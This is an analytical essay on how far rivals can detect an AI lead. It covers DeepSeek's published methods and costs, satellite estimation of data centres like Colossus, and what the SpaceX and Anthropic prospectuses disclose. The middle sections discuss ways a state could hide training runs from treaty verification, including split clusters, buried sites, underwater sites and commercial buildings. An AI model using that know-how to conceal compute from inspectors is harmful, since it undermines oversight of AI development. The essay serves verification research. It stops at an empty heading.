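Few people outside the field had read the papers, and many inside it had not acted on them. GRPO was free for anyone to use from February 2024, but *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes its popularity to its efficiency and the success of R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might owe something to R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news report. Researchers seem to have taken up the method only after seeing what it could do.

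The timing of the crash also suggests that publication alone made little impression. DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure in December, but share prices collapsed only in late January, when people could already try the product. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* notes that the company's app quickly reached the top of the iPhone App Store's charts. Investors who would never open a technical report could ask R1 a question and watch it reason.

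Even so, a careful reader of the papers could not have confidently predicted how well R1 would perform. The 2024 paper reported that its algorithm raised a small model's score on one mathematics test by about five percentage points. That was weak evidence that the same algorithm would raise the AIME score of a model almost a hundred times larger by more than sixty points. DeepSeek probably did not know this either until it ran the experiment. R1-Lite-Preview was a better clue because outsiders could test it directly.

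Confidence in export controls probably made the clues easier to dismiss. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and observers could reason that a company without enough chips could not build a frontier model. It is hard to show how many analysts believed this before January 2025, but some still trusted the controls after R1. The Cipher Brief's article estimated the American lead at 7 to 10 months and conceded that DeepSeek had shown how fragile it was, but argued that investment and the growing effect of chip controls could preserve or even extend it.

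The controls did make DeepSeek's work harder. The H800 was a version of an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, and Washington banned its sale to China as well in 2023. Much of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes ways around those slow connections, such as overlapping calculation with communication so that chips do not sit idle. But observers who thought the controls capped what a Chinese laboratory could achieve underestimated what it could do with a few thousand chips.

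### What the $5.6 million paid for

The published cost of V3 covers one successful training run at an assumed rental price. The run used 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also excludes salaries and, because it is based on a rental price, the cost of buying and housing 2,048 chips.

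The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 looks credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training compute to V3's published design and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10% below DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. V3 therefore needed about as much computing power as expected for its size and design. This check cannot show how many failed or exploratory runs came before the successful one.

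Many readers misunderstood the figure. Just Security gives roughly $6 million as the reported cost of training R1, but DeepSeek had given that number for V3. The January paper on R1 included no cost, according to heise online. People also compared the cost of a single training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which include buildings, staff, research and years of chip purchases. It is fairer to compare training runs. Rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Scientific American, so DeepSeek's saving was perhaps three- to fifteenfold. That is still impressive, but it is weak evidence that American companies had wasted their money.

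The cost of R1 itself came out eight months later, on 17 September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its supplement put the additional training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, of which R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, R1 for $82,000 and the preparation of training examples for $10,000. Together with V3's cost, this makes about $5.9 million for the final runs. Like the earlier figure, the new one leaves out preparatory experiments, in this case ones that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with different chips.

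During peer review, DeepSeek disclosed the price and, at the referees' request, technical details and a description of the training data. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a referee, said the company "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. However, DeepSeek did not release the data itself.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" in a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*. They objected that it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly obtained by distilling American models. DeepSeek had denied doing so for R1's reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning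 capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports the same objection.

The agencies are right that the figure leaves out the cost of data, but DeepSeek never claimed that it covered more than the chips. The size of the omission depends on how the data is priced. The agencies mention billions of tokens. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of the published total. The research that made the American models worth copying cost far more, and a laboratory that copies their answers does not pay for it. If that is what the agencies mean by the true cost, their objection is serious, but it concerns who paid for the progress rather than how many chips DeepSeek used.

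Release dates also weaken the objection. Most of the American models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's targets, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. Their answers could have helped DeepSeek's later models, but not the version of V3 whose cost was in dispute.

### A similar surprise in June 2026

Western intelligence agencies may have been similarly surprised in 2026. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning about AI and hacking. The agencies expected frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years*. The statement named no company or model.

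That same week Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column on AI competition, reported that China and Japan had gained on the United States faster than intelligence agencies had expected. Unnamed officials told Axios that this helped to explain the warning's urgency. The evidence for a second surprise is therefore weaker than for the first. The agencies' statement does not admit to one, and Axios does not give the estimate they got wrong. Officials who want stricter controls also have some reason to stress how quickly rivals are gaining. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) also links the advice to fears that China, Russia and other hostile states may soon catch up, but does not claim that events had moved faster than the agencies forecast.

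The Japanese and Chinese advances that Axios describes also differ in kind. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had launched Fugu Ultra, a system that passes work between publicly available models, including American ones. Its strength depends on other companies' models, so an intelligence agency could learn little from it about Japan's own ability to train a model. The Chinese advance was more substantial. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked alongside GPT-5.5 on one public leaderboard and cost about a fifth as much to run.

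If the agencies did expect a longer lead, they could have corrected that expectation using published measurements. Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates from that spring ranged from about four months to about eight. The best Chinese models were also free to download, so an agency could have tested them itself without any espionage.

A fact can be in print and still be unknown to the people whose decisions depend on it. Someone has to read the paper or test the model, see why it matters, and convince a person with money or authority. Kurchatov had good intelligence about the American bomb in 1944 and still could not get enough support from Beria. The papers behind R1 meant little to investors and officials until they saw the finished product.

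This delay gives a country trying to hide a lead some protection, but the country cannot plan on it. DeepSeek's algorithm attracted little notice for eleven months, although the company had published it. The delay ended when R1 came out, and researchers then had every detail they needed to copy the method. A leader that does not publish its method leaves rivals no papers to go back to, which is why OpenAI lost less by showing what o1 could do than it would have by publishing the method.

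## Colossus: why large computing sites are hard to hide

A laboratory can leave its methods unpublished, but it still needs buildings to house its chips. In April 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began converting a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. It installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips there in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine. In 2025 the company, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, started a larger site nearby, Colossus 2. It advertised both sites, so they show how much outsiders can learn when the owner does not try to hide. A government that wanted secrecy could withhold the paperwork and avoid publicity, but it would still need the buildings.

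### What outsiders learned in Memphis

Much of the evidence came from people who objected to pollution. xAI powered Colossus partly with gas turbines, and in April 2025 environmental campaigners obtained aerial photographs showing 35 of them, according to DatacenterDynamics. Because a photograph doesn't establish that a turbine is running, the campaigners also released thermal images, which show heat. These showed more than 30 turbines running without a permit, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. County officials maintained that xAI needed no permit, but in July they issued one for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), the legal group behind the images, replied that a satellite image from 1 July still showed at least 24.

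xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued over 27 turbines that it said had no permit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that the plaintiffs believed there were 33 turbines on the site and that the state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have been adding turbines in the meantime, which would explain part of the difference. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, which satellite images could not have established.

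Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a running record of the first site, also draws on a disclosure by the electricity provider, the turbine permit and Musk's posts, which broke down the chips by type. But an owner's statements need checking. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts. It is therefore also difficult to exaggerate a lead to discourage rivals, at least when the claim is about the size of a site.

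Outsiders' estimates of the first cluster at Colossus 2 proved accurate. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers on the site, put their capacity at roughly 200 MW and concluded that this was enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. SpaceX's share prospectus later gave about 110,000 chips and 210 MW. Musk had already posted pictures of the equipment, which SemiAnalysis could also draw on, but the chillers alone were enough to estimate the power closely.

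### From cooling fans to chip counts

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation uses this to estimate IT power, the power that goes to the computing equipment itself:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Epoch calculated their combined capacity as 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW.

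The next step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overheads)

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,390 watts with its share of the servers, networking and other computing equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 139 MW. If Epoch does not know which chips a site uses, it looks at which chips the owner has bought and assumes they go into service about three months after the sale. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

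Based on manufacturers' specifications, the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate. In practice the errors seem smaller. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure, although Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably uses between 71 and 140 MW.

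Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch's model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes that step harder for others to repeat.

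The estimates are most reliable where several kinds of evidence agree. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site has had 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents since June 2026, at a cost of $35.8 billion. The prospectus had announced an expansion of at least 220,000 chips. Satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for about 850 MW of computing and enough power equipment for about 900 MW, so Epoch concluded that the expansion had happened on time. It expects the site to have 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027.

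Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. At its launch it covered about 15%, at 13 American sites. Most of the missing compute is probably not secret. Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, and the many smaller ones together hold a lot of compute.

### What 100,000 chips can train

The size of a site sets an upper limit on the training runs it can do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Suppose that 100,000 of them reach 35% of that peak speed and run for 90 days, each of which has 86,400 seconds:

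100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 35% is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 and the independent estimate of its training compute together imply about 30%. Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which make an H100 twice as fast, so the total for an efficient run might be higher, approaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

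The table applies the same assumptions to the models whose training compute came up earlier. The last column shows how long each run would take on only 10,000 chips.

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | IT power | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW | 10 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,100 | 3 MW | 19 days |
| GPT-5 (speculative) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 | 34 MW | 7 months |
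| The example above | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 139 MW | 2.5 years |

The original Colossus could have done about four GPT-5-sized training runs in 90 days, if Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is roughly right. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's needs so few chips that almost any large data centre could host it. Since a follower can reach a given level of capability with much less compute than the leader used, its training runs are easier to hide than the leader's.

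### Where a training run could hide

Satellites can usually find a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which uses at least 10 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten study how countries could enforce a treaty limiting AI, and work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, it fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

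The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from a program that sorted satellite images, found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is trying to hide it, they think outsiders cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

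Hendrycks (an AI-safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) are more confident. They write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the site. Their main example, a compound in the American desert for a national project to build superintelligence, would be hard to miss.

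In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that a large training run could be split across clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such clusters would match the 100,000 chips in the example, and each would use about 7 MW, below the level at which satellite detection works well. Mauricio Baker and colleagues also list training across many small clusters as a difficulty for inspectors in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). But the chips have to exchange updates constantly, which is slower between cities than within a building. Twenty sites also mean twenty sets of staff, landlords and suppliers. If each site had an independent 1% chance of exposure each month (an invented figure), all twenty would stay secret for six months only about 30% of the time.

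A training run inside an ordinary commercial data centre is probably the easiest to hide, because the building is already publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Bitcoin mines, smelters and paper mills also draw that much power around the clock, so an electricity bill does not identify an AI site. Size is again the limit, because far fewer buildings can supply 139 MW, and moving the other customers out would attract attention.

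Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a single secret project is unlikely to own every untraced chip. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because so few companies make the chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A secret project in a leading country would not need to smuggle chips, but it would still have to order them, along with cooling and power equipment, and Baker and colleagues point out that the suppliers' records could expose it.

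Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried data centre takes three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. xAI took about seven months, which is unusually fast, to go from buying the Colossus 2 warehouse to running its first cluster. Even at that pace, a buried site would take 21 to 35 months, several times the current American lead. Construction would have to begin long before anyone knew how many chips the site should hold. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would grow between eight and 32 times during construction, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that adding ten times as many chips to a finished bunker would be prohibitively difficult.

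The estimate of several hundred billion dollars deserves some caution because Hendrycks and colleagues do not break it down, and it seems to apply to the world's largest supercomputer. Epoch usually estimates that a site above ground costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and it puts the first 100,000 chips at Colossus at $5.3 billion. Burying a site of that size would cost far less than several hundred billion. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that countries deter one another by threatening each other's data centres, which works only if bunkers are impractical.

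*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling are manageable, since undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW required and the sea removes the heat. Repairs are the problem. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Some repairs require a person to unplug a connector, clean it and plug it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule.

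An underwater site would also be conspicuous during construction. The largest capsule Microsoft tested used 240 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt site would need more than 600 of them. The world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, and most broadcast their position. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land as an ordinary factory.

Research into better algorithms is much easier to hide than a training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory still needs more compute to confirm them. Scher lists 28 ways to check on AI research, and for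 secret projects he ranks whistleblowers first and intelligence-gathering second, ahead of inspections.

### The same questions in China

Chinese sites have fewer public records than American ones, but satellites can measure them in the same way. Epoch learns a lot about American data centres from permits that local governments put online, and such records are harder to find in many other countries. Chinese builders also often put substations inside plain rectangular buildings, while American substations are usually outdoors.

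Epoch AI had to rely on smaller clues for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. According to *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch judged that buildings were operating by the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images and, at one building, by the cars parked outside. Water vapour above another building's cooling towers suggested that it was still running. A local government notice gave the date a further building passed a completion check. Epoch's estimate for August 2026 is 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

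Huawei's weaker chips make the sites that use them easier to notice. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.85. A Chinese site with Huawei chips therefore needs roughly two and a half times as much power and cooling to do the same work. At Horinger's rate, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would use 21 MW, well above the level at which analysts using satellite images start to miss sites.

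Bigger Chinese projects have come to light mainly through leaks and claims. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, writes that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that could eventually use about a gigawatt of power. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The sources for these stories may have reasons to make China look strong or weak.

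China could hide a moderate-sized run among its many existing buildings, which included 633 large data centres in 2023 (Hanso, 2025). But it probably could not hide enough compute to overturn the American advantage. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory. This estimate excludes foreign chips that Chinese companies have smuggled or rented abroad.

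Images also cannot always show who uses an American site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google's site in Nebraska at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

### What the buildings do not reveal

A rival that knows the size of a site may still not know whose models run there. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of the original Colossus, which by then held 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch compared satellite images from February and mid-June and found no major change apart from some solar panels next to the building. Without the announcement, an analyst would have kept counting that compute as xAI's.

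It is also hard to tell whether a site is training models or running finished ones for customers, which is called inference. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use its 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia for inference, not training. A laboratory can also move chips between customers, experiments and a large training run without any visible change on the roof. A rival could estimate a site's IT power to within a factor of 1.4 and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much of it went into one model.

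The amount of compute also does not determine how good the model will be. Kimi K2.5 nearly matches GPT-5 on Epoch's index with far less. The chips DeepSeek used to train V3, the basis of R1, would need only about 3 MW. Even if American analysts had listed every Chinese data centre above 10 MW in late 2024, they could not have learned from the list that one of the world's best reasoning models was a few weeks away.

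## The SpaceX and Anthropic share prospectuses: what investors must be told

A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish much about who rents a data centre and what they pay, which satellite images cannot show. It does so in a prospectus filed on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, published its prospectus on 20 May 2026. Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from SpaceX, published its own on 26 October, and any rival could download both for free.

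### Why laboratories need outside money

A laboratory has to order computing capacity long before it knows what that capacity will earn. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them, but only because revenue had grown about fourteenfold.

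Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is roughly 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so it probably went public to pay for future compute rather than to cover past losses.

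What investors may know depends on how they invest. American law requires no prospectus when a company sells shares only to wealthy or professional investors, although the company must not deceive them. Large private investors negotiate for regular accounts, budgets and sometimes a board seat. However, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic but has no vote, board seat or observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Small investors may get little beyond the right to inspect certain records for a proper purpose under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

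Lenders usually require regular accounts and a warning if the borrower breaks the terms of the loan. If the loan pays for chips, they also want to know what the chips are and who will rent them. In 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone sought investors for about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* already described the parts of that debt and named four states where the data centres would reportedly be.

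Anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, can read what a listed company tells its public shareholders. The company must publish audited accounts every year, unaudited accounts every quarter, and a notice within four business days of certain major events. An unlisted company must generally report too if it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 holders of one class of shares, though shares that employees received as pay mostly do not count.

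Shareholders have a right to information even when they have no power over the company. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic must still disclose its accounts to public shareholders, even though they cannot outvote the founders.

### Form S-1 and the draft before it

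A company of Anthropic's size must include three years of audited income and cash-flow statements, two audited balance sheets and unaudited figures for the current year. It must also describe trends and commitments that could affect its finances and list the risks to the investment. It must attach its material contracts, including any that its business substantially depends on.

The law gives companies a reason to disclose too much rather than too little. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one it needed to include. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A risk factor can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let part of a lawsuit against Google's parent, Alphabet, go ahead on those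 grounds.

A company can first submit a confidential draft to the SEC, whose staff then ask for changes. The company must publish its filing and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so the draft stage delays disclosure but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft, and it filed publicly almost five months later.

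The draft did not stay confidential that long. Reuters reported Anthropic's compute spending on 29 September, after 120 days, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic would spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and would owe about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity. On 20 October The Wall Street Journal reported results for the first half of 2026 from a newer draft, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026).

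Drafts can also contain facts that the company later removes. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the financial-data firm PitchBook saw a SpaceX draft that put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure missing from the published prospectus. That figure presumably excluded the chips, since Epoch AI usually estimates $38 million per megawatt for a whole site.

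### What SpaceX revealed about Anthropic

Twelve days before Anthropic submitted even a draft of its own accounts, SpaceX published what Anthropic would pay it to rent computing capacity. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with lower payments in the first two months, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. In the same passage, SpaceX disclosed that it was training Grok 5, an unreleased model, at Colossus 2.

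The rental itself was already public. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, had posted about its extension to the second site, according to Verdict. The prospectus disclosed the terms, and an Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the monthly price to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

A rival could infer more from the price than SpaceX had disclosed. If Anthropic were renting only the 276,000 H100-equivalents at the first Colossus, it would be paying about $6.20 an hour for each, three times the rate DeepSeek assumed when it estimated V3's cost. A chip shortage might explain some of the difference, but the fee probably also covered a good deal of capacity at Colossus 2.

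SpaceX was one of several suppliers whose filings disclosed details of Anthropic's computing deals. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the data-centre company TeraWulf recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028. It also traces the debt behind Anthropic's leased Google chips through the filings of four other companies. However, Anthropic's agreement with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings.

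### What Anthropic revealed about itself

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Serving paying customers took at most 27%. A rival that saw only Anthropic's products and sales could easily have assumed that most of the spending went on serving customers.

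The prospectus also listed the main suppliers of compute. The table gives the October terms, except for Google's minimum, which is the amended figure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised this minimum from $114.5 billion in an amended filing on 2 November.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google chips, leased | about $161.2 billion | some in 2026, more from 2027 |
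| Google | Google chips | at least $121.3 billion | to 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | up to $120.5 billion | full capacity expected in December 2026 |
| Amazon | includes Amazon's own chips | at least $110 billion | to 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | up to $44.6 billion | to 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | about $41.3 billion | to 2034 |
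| AMD | AMD chips | over $20 billion, not fixed | first capacity in 2027 |

The contract with SpaceXAI had grown since May, from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion at full delivery. It is the easiest to end, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic must pay most of its other suppliers unless they break the contract or fail to deliver. A rival can therefore tell which capacity Anthropic is almost certain to have and which it might lose.

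Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, against 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Many are routine, but some bear on the lead. Anthropic warned investors that its models now contribute to its own research, and that progress might outrun its ability to test and protect new models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making this loop, in which AI builds better AI, the core of the business plan. Anthropic also warned of state-backed hackers, applicants who use false identities to get inside the company, and outsiders who might pressure its employees to share data, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from these warnings.

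The amendment of 2 November was more informative. It added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic had bought extra compute at short notice, which usually costs more, so it had evidently run short over the summer. According to Inc. Russia, the safety text discloses that Anthropic had used AI to develop models and had failed to notice jumps in their capabilities until development was finished. Anthropic added that its internal assessments suggest AI could soon speed up its research sharply, although it has not yet judged any model to have crossed that threshold.

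A rival can learn something from that passage about Anthropic's level that no customer could find by testing a product. The passage is vague, and a company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful. But Anthropic could face lawsuits if the statement were false, which makes it more credible than the same claim made in an interview.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, passing the record $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its filing of 2 November came 33 days after the end of the quarter it described, a short delay compared with a lead of four to eight months. Anthropic's annual report for 2026 is due by the end of March 2027, and quarterly reports will follow, so rivals will be able to track changes in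 its spending.

### Estimating Anthropic's training capacity in 2027

Of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. An analyst can turn this sum into a rough number of chips. If *P* is a year's payments, *c* is the price of one H100-equivalent for an hour, and a year has 8,760 hours, then

H100-equivalents = P / (c × 8,760)

The rental price is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 come to about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Spread over five years, that is 74 cents an hour before electricity, staff and the owner's profit, so a rental price between $1 and $3 seems reasonable. The table assumes that 66% of the chips go to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of 2026. It also assumes that one training run gets a quarter of those chips (an invented figure) for 90 days at 35% of their peak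 speed.

| Price per hour | All H100-equivalents | Research and internal use | One 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8.0 million | 5.3 million | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| $2 | 4.0 million | 2.6 million | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| $3 | 2.7 million | 1.8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Even the lowest row gives about 18 times Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. A rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will be able to train a model in 2027 with more than ten times GPT-5's compute, but not that it will do so. If the largest run got a twentieth of the research chips, every number in the last column would be a fifth as large.

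The total could also be too low or too high. It covers only fixed commitments, and it may leave out SpaceXAI capacity that Anthropic could cancel. The amended filing gives another $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. On the other hand, some of the money may pay for equipment that arrives late or for things other than chips. The suppliers' dates help detect delays, because satellite images can show whether a building due in 2027 has its cooling equipment on the roof.

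### What stays out of a prospectus

Securities law does not require a laboratory to publish its training methods, weights or test results for unreleased models. A company may withhold a material fact unless a rule requires disclosure or the omission makes another statement misleading. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic did not break down its compute by chip type or in gigawatts, or explain how it decides the split between training, research and customers. A rival can therefore use the prospectus to estimate Anthropic's resources well, but would learn little about how it uses them.

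Investors could still learn indirectly about a large leap in an unreleased model. If the company expected the model to transform its revenue or expose it to regulation, it might have to disclose that as a trend or a risk. It could describe the effect without naming the model, though a rival would then know that something had changed.

### The legal exits

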